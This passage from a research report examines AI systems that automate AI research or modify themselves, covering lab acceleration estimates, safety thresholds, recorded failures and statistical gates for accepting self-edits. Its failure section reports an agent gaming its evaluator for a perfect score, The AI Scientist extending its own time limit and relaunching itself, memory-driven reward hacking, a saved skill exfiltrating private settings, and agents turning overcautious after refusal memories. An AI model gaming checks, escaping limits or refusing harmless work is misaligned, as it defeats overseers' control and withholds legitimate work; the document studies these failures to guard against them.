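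Shares elsewhere were much lower. Fortune (2026) reported in January that AI generated about 30% of Microsoft's code in April 2025 and about 29% of Python functions by US programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site. These figures come from different dates and methods, so the comparison is rough.

When a model writes code, an engineer usually directs and reviews the work, and much of the code has nothing to do with how a model learns. Two of Anthropic's experiments come closer to configuring learning. In the first, Claude receives code that trains a small model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speed-up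 depends heavily on how slow the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against assuming that real training runs would speed up as much. People set the goal and the checks in advance, and success meant doing the same job faster.

The second experiment did involve how a model learns. Several Claude agents had to find a way for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. If the weak model scored 60% and the strong model 80%, for example, a result of 70% would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method also did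 not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells.

Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement about what to try next. The researchers found 129 moments when a member of staff had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models what they would have done. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the human choice had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models therefore seem useful for catching mistakes but not ready to replace the researchers, even when another Claude model is the judge.

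### OpenAI's index and its research intern

When OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models Sol, Terra and Luna in July 2026, it gave each a score on an internal "RSI Index", short for recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists the index together with four tests of AI research:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging research systems | 50.0% | 50.8% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
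| KernelGen (code for graphics processors) | 29.3% | 22.4% | 49.2% | 61.1% |
| NanoGPT (named after a small program for training language models) | 2.7% | 1.7% | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | 38.8% | 29.6% | 51.5% | 50.3% |
| RSI Index | 41.7% | 41.9% | 56.3% | 57.9% |

The index has a misleading name, since it measures skill at research tasks and not whether a model improves itself. Outsiders also can't reconstruct it from the four test scores, because it isn't their average, which would be 47.3% for Sol. Luna did worse than GPT-5.5 on three of the four tests but has a slightly higher index. Sol's largest gain over GPT-5.5 was in writing faster code for processors. Sol trailed the cheaper Terra on NanoGPT and PostTrainBench Lite, the tests closest to configuring another model's learning.

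OpenAI's closest case to self-configuration happened outside the index. According to The Decoder, Sol post-trained the smaller Luna autonomously from a fairly underspecified prompt, which suggests that Sol made many of the training choices. People still decided that Luna needed training, and training a smaller model is far less than building a successor.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company might have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its first goal, having judged its own system by its own definition. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human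 direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The supporting data show heavy use of agents, with a lot of human help. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. This ratio measures running time, so a day spent on a failed idea counts as much as a day spent on a successful one. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. Researchers also ran more experiments than before, but OpenAI points out that its computing supply had grown considerably too.

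### AlphaEvolve in Google's training runs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, has written code used to train Gemini, a leading model. Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and an evolutionary search builds on the better versions. Google used it to find better ways of dividing up large matrix multiplications, which made that operation 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres.

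The 23% speedup saved only 1% of training time because the operation was a small part of training. An operation that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so a 1% overall saving means that it took up roughly 5% of training time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved only that 5%. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the time that part takes.

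AlphaEvolve improved the training of the models it runs on, which creates a kind of feedback loop. But Google's engineers chose the target and the tests, and the new code performs the same calculation faster. DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said that each cycle took months.

Across these reports, the AI system never chose its own goal, and it had a free hand in the learning procedure only in limited cases:

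| Work | Who set the goal | What judged the result | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's code at Anthropic | Staff | Staff and an automatic Claude reviewer | Software of all kinds |
| Speeding up a small training program | Anthropic | Fixed correctness checks and a timer | Speed of training |
| Weak model supervising a strong one | Anthropic | Scoring rules written by people | How a model learns |
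| OpenAI's research agents | Researchers | Researchers, and an AI classifier for the statistics | Mainly research code and experiments |
| AlphaEvolve | Google engineers | Automatic tests | Speed of training and use of data centres |

### How much faster research has become

Counts of code and agent hours don't show whether AI itself is improving faster. To investigate this, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staffing and AI use. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025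 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. So the acceleration, if real, comes mainly from people and AI working together.

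The estimate depends heavily on how METR analysed the data, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9, and falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, so readers can't check it.

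Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculated how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double overall progress (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Progress comes from both more computing and better algorithms. If each normally contributes 1 unit a year, the total is 2. To double the total to 4 while computing still contributes 1, algorithms must contribute 3, so algorithmic progress has to triple.

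Better algorithms depend on researchers' labour and on computing for experiments. If both matter equally, a common economic model makes progress proportional to √(labour × computing). Tripling progress with the same computing takes nine times as much effective labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty in the first step, which gives a range of 4 to 9. She settles on about 10 because new ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

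This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Cotra assumed the equal weights. If labour had a weight of one third, tripling algorithmic progress would take 27 times as much labour. In a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026, the median respondent reported producing four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. In the model with equal weights, that increase would double algorithmic progress and make overall progress only 1.5 times as fast.

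Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) found that, under standard economic models, merging eight times as much code implies that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with this conclusion, which assumes that each line is as useful and concise as before. Anthropic's account of fixes that nobody would otherwise have made is a good reason to doubt that assumption.

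None of these estimates has a proper comparison group of similar researchers doing similar work without AI. METR ran a randomised trial of this kind in 2025, with 16 experienced programmers. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed that it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the gap between what the programmers believed and what METR measured is still a reason to be cautious about every staff survey. Comparison groups also become harder to recruit as AI becomes more useful. When METR tried a new experiment, more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. In February 2026, METR concluded that the data were unreliable and probably understated the benefit.

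Surveys are easier to run but not much help. In a survey METR published in May 2026, respondents' median estimates were that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 and their speed by 3. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR also reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report, and found that it provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks for basic details about Anthropic's fourfold figure, such as the wording of the question and how long people spent answering.

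The organisations reporting these results also have interests at stake. Rapid progress attracts investors and staff, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions that Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public. METR took no payment, but it relies on companies for access and acknowledges that it could lose some of that access by criticising redactions. Both organisations published several facts that weaken their own headline figures, which makes deliberate exaggeration less likely but is not a substitute for open data.

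### Thresholds and the power to stop

Developers treat the automation of AI research as a danger in its own right, and their safety frameworks define levels at which they should take stronger precautions:

| Framework | Lower or only level for speed | Level for full automation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 version | The model helps each researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | The model can do AI research fully automatically, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a new generation of models in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for months |
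| Anthropic, July 2026 version | Progress is, or soon will be, twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | – |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 version | Use of the model has substantially accelerated AI progress | The model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

OpenAI judged in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that none of the three models reached the company's lower level, called High. Anthropic was closer to its own threshold. Cotra reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" that threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

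A threshold of this type is hard to apply. The estimate of 1.9 is just below 2, its confidence interval includes values on both sides, and the figure for all developers is well below 2. The choice of baseline could determine whether the threshold is met, and Anthropic makes that choice. A measure of speed also shows changes late, because it takes several months of data to distinguish a faster trend from a chance run of strong models.

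OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, concentrates on containing models and being able to stop them. The company trains its models without live internet access, and a job halts automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a halt, and a central system then stops the model's output within 35 seconds. A model must pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* adds that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any leading reinforcement-learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation, but OpenAI describes this as an aspiration.

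These measures meet part of the requirement that people can stop a self-configuring system. They don't undo what the system has already done, and stopping one model doesn't necessarily slow the research. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, the computing assigned to models of that class fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved work to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

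### What researchers expect

Clune and Kirsch expect learned learning procedures to replace designed ones. The best version of their argument assumes only that a search can try far more possibilities than a researcher can and that computing will keep getting cheaper. Search would then eventually replace human design for any component with a clear measure of success, even if the machine were no cleverer than a researcher. DiscoRL is a good example, because its rule improved with more environments and computing.

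The laboratory reports fit this view only partly. The agents at Anthropic and OpenAI read code, form hypotheses and test them one at a time, much as human researchers do. This is closer to an automated version of what Clune called the manual path than to his AI-generating algorithm. If such agents become good at finding learning rules, the rules could continue to be designed for a long time, but by AI. They would then be easier to control, since they would be readable code.

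In December 2025, Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, then both researchers at Meta, argued that developers should aim for AI that does research with people instead of AI that improves itself without them. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, they propose that people and AI work together at every stage, from choosing problems to running experiments. They think this would be faster, because people and AI currently have different strengths, and safer, because people who take part in each advance understand it and can steer it. Developers made models good at coding by building tests and training data for it, and they could do the same for collaboration.

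Anthropic's experiment on research judgement supports the claim that people and AI have different strengths. A researcher who accepted Claude's suggestions when their own choices were poor and ignored them when their choices were good would do better than the researcher or Claude alone, although telling those moments apart is much of the skill. The case for co-improvement is weaker in the longer term. If people become the slowest part of the process, a company that keeps them involved will fall behind one that doesn't, and co-improvement would need rules or agreements to sustain it. Anthropic already describes human code review as a bottleneck.

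Other researchers expect a shortage of some resource, usually computing power, to hold back even a very capable AI researcher. An idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one, as the method for weak supervision did at Anthropic, so large experiments are still needed however quickly agents produce ideas. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this in 2025 with data on leading AI companies. Labour could largely replace computing power in one version of their model, but not in another that accounted for the growing size of experiments at the frontier. The data therefore do not settle the most important quantity in Cotra's calculation.

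Data could also run short. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Reinforcement learning eases this shortage in programming and mathematics, where a system can generate its own problems and check its answers automatically. It helps much less where no reliable check exists, because progress there is limited by the ability to evaluate answers rather than by the supply of data.

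The most direct evidence is for a bottleneck in evaluation. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's tests of public models. Half of the time, the best models could complete tasks with checkable answers that take skilled people up to 27 hours, and this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the people METR tested. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A self-configuring system depends on its evaluator, so these results suggest that people can't yet hand over this part of the work.

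It isn't clear how long that will last, since METR also saw improvement on tasks that are hard to score. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis. At least one forecast has already proved too cautious. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

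Researchers agree more about the danger than about the timing. In August and September 2025, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the systems that are best at AI research for internal use. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, who have better information but also more reason to believe in their own work. The sample was small and selected for prominence, and the interviews took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured.

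## Recorded failures when systems change themselves

The researchers in these interviews worried mainly about what automated AI research could lead to, but systems that change themselves have already failed in smaller ways. Some raised their scores without doing the work. Others became less safe, lost abilities, or kept changes that only looked like improvements.

### Gaming the evaluator

One of the oldest cases is EURISKO, a program from around 1980 that wrote and revised its own rules of thumb. It rated each rule by the discoveries the rule had contributed to. One new rule quickly gained almost the highest possible rating, and EURISKO's creator, Douglas Lenat, found that the rule was adding its own name to other rules' discoveries. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, EURISKO depended heavily on its user to judge results and remove unproductive rules by hand.

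The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a similar case in a side experiment. Its language model sometimes made up the results of tools that it had not run, and the system's task was to change its agent's code to prevent this. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) reports that one version reached the perfect score of 2 by defeating the check instead of fixing the fault. That version was only two edits away from the original agent. Another version scored 1.67 through real improvements. The system's record of every edit let the researchers trace the perfect score to a single change. They had hidden the scoring code from the agent, and they saw more gaming when they left it visible.

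*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that carries out machine-learning studies from the first idea to the finished paper. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that when experiments exceeded their time limit in some runs of an early version, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives the limit as two hours. In another run, the system's code kept relaunching itself until someone intervened. The developers had done little to isolate the code, so the system could access the limits meant to contain it.

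To estimate how often such failures happen, researchers would have to count every run they checked, including those without failures. *The AI Scientist* says only that the problem arose "in some cases". Researchers are also more likely to publish striking failures than dull ones, and they can't publish failures they didn't notice.

Finding no harmful behaviour is also weak evidence that it is rare. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers found none in the agents it generated, and its main run on software repairs produced 80 new versions. If each version had an almost 4% chance of behaving harmfully, there would be a 5% chance of finding no cases among the 80, even with perfect checks and independent versions.

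### Becoming less safe while getting better

An agent can also become more dangerous without being attacked or gaming a test. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They looked for it in four parts of an agent: the model's weights, the memory, the tools, and the workflow (the sequence of steps the agent follows).

| What changed | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
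|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Safe responses to harmful requests | – | Lower in every model |
| Memory of past coding work | Requests for malicious code refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| | Requests for malicious code carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Memory of past ratings | Actions against the interests of users or the business | 0% | 71.8% |
| Tools | Unsafe handling of a risky task | Not measured | 65.5% |
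| Workflow | Requests for malicious code refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| | Requests for malicious code carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% |

In the first memory experiment, a coding agent worked on ordinary software repairs for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned. Shao and colleagues then gave it requests for malicious code, with those strategies in its prompt. Refusals fell by 45 percentage points, while successful attacks rose by 20. The 25-point difference reflects more cases in which the agent neither refused nor succeeded.

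The second memory experiment tested seven leading models on 40 invented cases. In one case, the agent's memory linked reassuring words with good outcomes, and the agent suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. This is a form of reward hacking, since the agent copied whatever had gone well before. The researchers wrote the memories themselves, so the 71.8% figure measures how models respond to misleading experience, not how often they acquire it.

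Shao and colleagues also let a customer-service agent build up its own memory over 100 simulated rounds. It behaved safely until about round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and then began to treat refunds as the way to earn ratings. This was a single run with ten test questions at each check, but it shows that a long period of good behaviour doesn't rule out a sudden change.

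The workflow result has a simpler explanation. An automatic search had replaced a single attempt at each task with three attempts and a step that chose among them. This step tended to prefer the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the most harmful one. If the new workflow refused only when all three attempts refused, and the attempts were independent, the refusal rate would fall from 36.3% to 0.363³ = 4.8%. The measured rate was 5.6%. This check is rough because the attempts were probably not fully independent, but it suggests that the refusal rate could fall this far without the model itself becoming less cautious. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent also made several attempts and had a model choose among them, so a change that helps with coding could also make a system refuse fewer harmful requests.

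The evidence on tools is weaker. Agents first did a harmless task in which they could write a tool, then a second task in which careless use of that kind of tool was dangerous. About half of the unsafe cases came from a flaw in the tool, and the rest from careless use of a sound one. But Shao and colleagues didn't test agents that wrote new code for the second task, and those agents might have been just as unsafe.

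To study changes to weights, the researchers tested models that had set themselves programming problems and trained on their attempts to solve them. The models gradually became less safe as they trained, although the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Further safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

### Why harmless experience can do harm

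In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents with seven different models collect experience only from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful tasks. All seven carried out more of the harmful tasks than before they collected the experience, on all three benchmarks. In a web-browsing test, the share of harmful tasks carried out rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

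Longer prompts can make models less reliable, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was then 38%, almost the same as at the start, so the content of the experience was responsible rather than its length. Records of completed tasks contain many examples of how to proceed but none of when to stop. The effect grew when the agents retrieved more records at once.

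The researchers also read the cases in which an agent had switched from safe to unsafe behaviour. In the household tests, between 18% and 39% of these switches, depending on the model, happened mainly because the agent had learned from the experience to format its actions correctly. The agent had previously been safe partly because it was incompetent, so some of the measured loss of safety comes from a gain in ability. Almost any method that makes an agent more capable would have the same effect.

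Adding memories of refusals largely prevented the rise in harmful behaviour, but the agents then began to refuse harmless tasks as well.

Harm can also spread from one task to another through what an agent saves. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that turn their experience into "skills", which are written procedures for later use. In their example, a user asks an agent to set up a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, and to save this as the standard method. Much later, someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent follows the saved procedure.

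Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agent and learning method, all with the same language model. Every combination saved unsafe skills, and 15 went on to cause harm in a new session that contained only harmless requests. However, nine of the 21 tasks in each sequence were deliberately malicious, so the experiment did not measure how often agents would save unsafe skills in normal use.

### How much depends on where researchers look

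*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) best illustrates the difference between possible and frequent failures. It gave agents simulated work as a personal assistant, with files covering a fictional user's email, health, finances and travel. Each agent did several tasks while it could revise its instructions, memory or tools. It then took safety tests with further changes switched off, and an agent that had never changed itself took the same tests.

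One agent wrote a tool that made hiding private details optional instead of automatic. Tools led to more failures than instructions or memory did. A flaw in a tool takes effect whenever the agent uses that tool, even if the agent's reasoning looks harmless.

Das and colleagues were looking for failures, so a program rewrote the safety tests to find versions that only the changed agent failed. On the final set, the changed agents failed 316 of 720 tests and the unchanged agents failed none. The zero is largely a product of the search. The researchers also counted the results for every version of a test that the program had tried:

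| 3,435 versions of the tests | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed agent failed | 1,105 | 32% |
| Unchanged agent failed | 833 | 24% |
| Only the changed agent failed | 514 | 15% |
| Only the unchanged agent failed | 242 | 7% |

On this count, self-modification raised the number of failures by about a third, which is serious but a much smaller difference than 316 against none. Even this increase may be too high, because the program kept rewriting the tests to bring out the difference. Neither figure estimates how often such an agent would fail in everyday use, where most requests don't test its judgement.

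The changed agents also completed more of the tasks in the final set, 47.2% compared with 35.7% for the unchanged agents. A developer who measured only completed tasks would have seen a clear improvement.

### Losing abilities

Self-modification can also make an agent less capable. In one of the nine combinations of model and changeable part that Das and colleagues tested, task completion fell by 12.5 percentage points because the agent had revised its tools to suit earlier tasks, making them less useful for later ones. Changes to weights can also reduce capability. SEAL gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones.

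A different kind of decline can occur when a system learns from its own answers. Suppose a model attempts 100 maths problems many times each. On 70 of them, it gives the right answer 70% of the time. On the other 30, it gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. Its average accuracy is 61%. The model then treats its most common answer to each problem as correct and trains until it always gives that answer. Accuracy rises to 70%, but the model now gets 30 problems wrong every time, and further training of this kind can't correct them. The system's own measure, how often it gives its most common answer, rises 33 points, from 67% to 100%, while accuracy rises only 9.

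In 2025, Shafayat and colleagues trained language models on maths problems, rewarding each answer that matched the model's own most common answer to the same problem. At first, accuracy rose about as much as it did in training with the correct answers. With longer training it collapsed, because a model can earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every problem. The researchers could detect the collapse only because they had the correct answers for comparison.

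Image classifiers that adapt to new images without labels can also get worse as they adapt. In 2023, Press and colleagues tested several such methods on very long streams of images whose quality kept changing. All but one of the established methods eventually did worse than a classifier that never adapted. Resetting the classifier to its original state at regular intervals worked at least as well as the more elaborate methods, which is a good reason to keep a way to undo changes.

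Rare knowledge is especially easy to lose. If one kind of sentence makes up 1% of a model's output and its successor trains on 100 sentences from that output, there is a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance that the sample includes none of that kind. Later generations then can't recover it. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain many things far rarer than 1%. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text from the one before, and found that quality declined over the generations. The decline was minor when they kept a tenth of the original human-written text in every round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, found that adding generated text to the original data, instead of replacing it, prevented the decline.

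Learning from self-generated material is therefore not harmful in itself, but a system gets worse when nothing outside it corrects its errors. The models that set themselves programming problems could reliably check their answers by running the code. They had no such check on safety, and their safety declined.

In their work on teachability, Wang and colleagues argue that a system might also lose its ability to learn from correction. They tested this on a small classifier that continued training well past its planned limit. Its accuracy barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.5%, but a fixed set of corrections then improved it by about 12% less than before. This difference is much smaller than the reported spread of results, and Wang and colleagues describe the experiment as a toy. The experiment illustrates a failure that ordinary tests would miss, but doesn't establish that it happens.

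### Luck that passes for progress

Because scores vary by chance, a system can get worse even if it doesn't game its evaluator or train on bad data. Suppose an agent can solve 30% of tasks of a certain kind, and the evaluator tests it on 50 of them. The standard deviation of its score is √(0.3 × 0.7/50), or about 6.5 percentage points. If a search produces 80 versions that are all exactly this good, the best score will typically be about 45%. The search will appear to have raised performance by half, although no version is better than the original agent.

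The error grows when the next round builds on the result. A version that can solve only 27% of tasks has about a one in four chance of scoring above 30%. If it does, a simple acceptance gate lets it replace the better agent, and its successors inherit whatever made it worse. A lucky score can also block progress. If the current version can solve 30% but scored 40%, a new version that can solve 34% has only about a one in seven chance of beating that score.

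The Darwin Gödel Machine's lower score on the full Polyglot benchmark fits this pattern, since the selected agent did worse there but the original agent did not. On SWE-bench, the system reduced this risk by testing its most promising versions on 200 tasks instead of 60.

One bad change can also hold back later ones, which helps explain why the system made so little progress without its archive. An archive lets the system return to an earlier version, but it doesn't show which scores were lucky. Statistical gates are meant to catch lucky scores by requiring stronger evidence before a change is accepted.

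### When bad behaviour declined

Self-improvement has sometimes had the opposite effect. AIDE²'s agents did less reward hacking as their search went on, and the Darwin Gödel Machine found an honest partial solution as well as a dishonest one. In *SEABench*, the unchanged agent failed 242 test versions that the self-modified agent passed. Self-modification may have made the agent safer in some of these cases, but agents also behave differently from one attempt to the next. Chance alone would produce about as many cases in each direction, so the excess of 272 in the harmful direction is better evidence of self-modification's effect than either count alone.

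Hiding how agents are scored probably explains part of the difference between the good and bad outcomes. AIDE² graded its agents on hidden data, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers saw less gaming when they hid the scoring code, though they give no counts. But one version still got a perfect score by cheating while the code was hidden.

The variety of tasks may matter as much, because a trick that works on one test is unlikely to work on all of AIDE²'s tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine's side experiment used only three tasks, all scored by the same check, so one trick was enough for a perfect score.

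Hidden scores and varied tasks would not have prevented most of the misevolution cases, because the agents were learning from feedback on ordinary tasks, not cheating. The same changes would have passed a hidden test of coding ability. Refusing was never the right response in those tasks, so the feedback never rewarded caution. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with memories of refusals shows that feedback rewarding caution does change behaviour, though it can make agents too cautious.

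Chance could also explain some of the contrast, because AIDE²'s decline in reward hacking and the Darwin Gödel Machine's side experiment each come from a single search. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to repeat the same search several times, varying only whether the scores are hidden and how many kinds of task the scores cover.

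## Tests of ways to keep self-configuring systems under control

### Telling improvement from luck

Suppose a system proposes 100 useless edits to itself, and each has a 5% chance of passing the acceptance gate by luck. On average five will pass, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%. A long search will therefore accumulate useless changes even if the gate looks strict for any single edit.

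Testing each version on more tasks makes comparisons between versions more precise, but slowly. If two versions each attempt n separate tasks and solve about half of them, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is √(0.5/n). Telling a success rate of 53% from one of 50% at two standard errors requires 2√(0.5/n) = 0.03, or about 2,200 tasks per version. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested even its most promising versions on only 200 tasks.

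Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed to compare them, because only the tasks on which they disagree help determine which is better. If they disagree on 10% of tasks, about 440 tasks are enough to detect the same difference.

*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) builds a gate on this idea for agents that improve by editing a document of written instructions. The usual gate keeps any edit that raises the average score. SAGE counts the tasks that an edit fixes and breaks, and accepts the edit only if a useless edit would have a low chance of doing as well. If an edit fixes 8 tasks and breaks none, that chance is 1 in 256, or 0.4%. If it fixes 28 and breaks 20, the net gain is again 8 tasks, but the chance is about 16%. SAGE can also give broken tasks extra weight and limit how many it allows.

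With the model DeepSeek-V4, the usual gate accepted edits that broke 36.5% of previously solved tasks on the benchmark LiveMath and 42.8% on OfficeQA. With SAGE, both figures fell to zero, and the final score rose from 34.2 to 48.8 on LiveMath and from 32.9 to 45.1 on OfficeQA. SAGE had the highest final score in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Its average gain was 8.7 points. Comparing the versions task by task, without the statistical test, accounted for 6.2 of those points.

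People still had to tune how strict the gate should be. SAGE also reuses the same validation tasks for every decision, and its test limits the error for one edit at a time, so it doesn't solve the problem of the 100 edits.

### Checking as often as one likes

An ordinary statistical test is valid only if someone decides in advance how many tasks to use. A system that checks the results as they arrive, and stops as soon as they look good, is more likely to get a good result by luck. Ten evenly spaced checks raise the false positive rate of a standard two-sided test from 5% to about 19%.

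Anytime-valid tests avoid this problem. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses one that works like a betting game. The gate starts with one unit of imaginary money. Whenever the two versions disagree on a task, it bets half its money that the new version got the task right, so a win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the new version is no better than the old one, these bets are fair at best, and the chance of reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. The gate therefore accepts an edit when its money reaches 20 units. Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6, but a single loss raises the number of wins needed to ten.

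ZayxShawn tested the gate on small language models that solved school maths problems while another model proposed edits to their instructions. The gate judged edits on 40 problems, and a separate set of 120 showed whether the accepted edits helped. In one experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction, so removing it would be a real improvement. A gate that kept any edit with a higher score accepted about three edits per run, and 30% to 42% of them didn't help on the separate problems. In every run, PACE accepted only the real improvement. It also used about 18% fewer evaluations, because it could stop early.

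In another experiment, there was no large improvement to find. The simple gate accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, of which 72% to 100% were useless or harmful, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run.

An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did as well as PACE's betting method in the main planted experiment. The results therefore support using some statistical test more than they support the betting method in particular. The betting method's advantage is that nobody has to choose the right number of problems in advance. PACE also missed part of a weaker improvement, gaining 14 of a possible 18 points. Its 5% limit applies to each edit separately, so 100 useless edits could still lead to five false acceptances on average.

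### One error budget for a whole run

Statistical Gödel Machines set a limit for the whole run. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, keep the search for changes separate from the test that confirms them:

1. The system proposes changes and screens them on development data.
2. It chooses one candidate and freezes both the candidate and the test.
3. It reserves part of a fixed error budget before it sees any results.
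4. It compares the candidate with the current version on newly drawn data, and adopts the candidate only if the evidence is strong enough for the reserved share.
5. It records the outcome. A failed attempt also uses up its share, and restarting the system doesn't restore the budget.

With a total error budget of 5%, attempt k can receive 5%/(k(k + 1)). The first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%, and the shares never add up to more than 5%. If each test is valid, the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is at most 5%, compared with 99.4% in the example of 100 useless edits. The guarantee is weaker than the original Gödel machine's, because it doesn't establish that adopting a change is better than continuing to search.

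Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs in which a program repeatedly changed one setting of a method for calculating integrals. They knew the true effect of every change, so they could count the mistakes:

| Gate | Runs with a false acceptance | Final success rate | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
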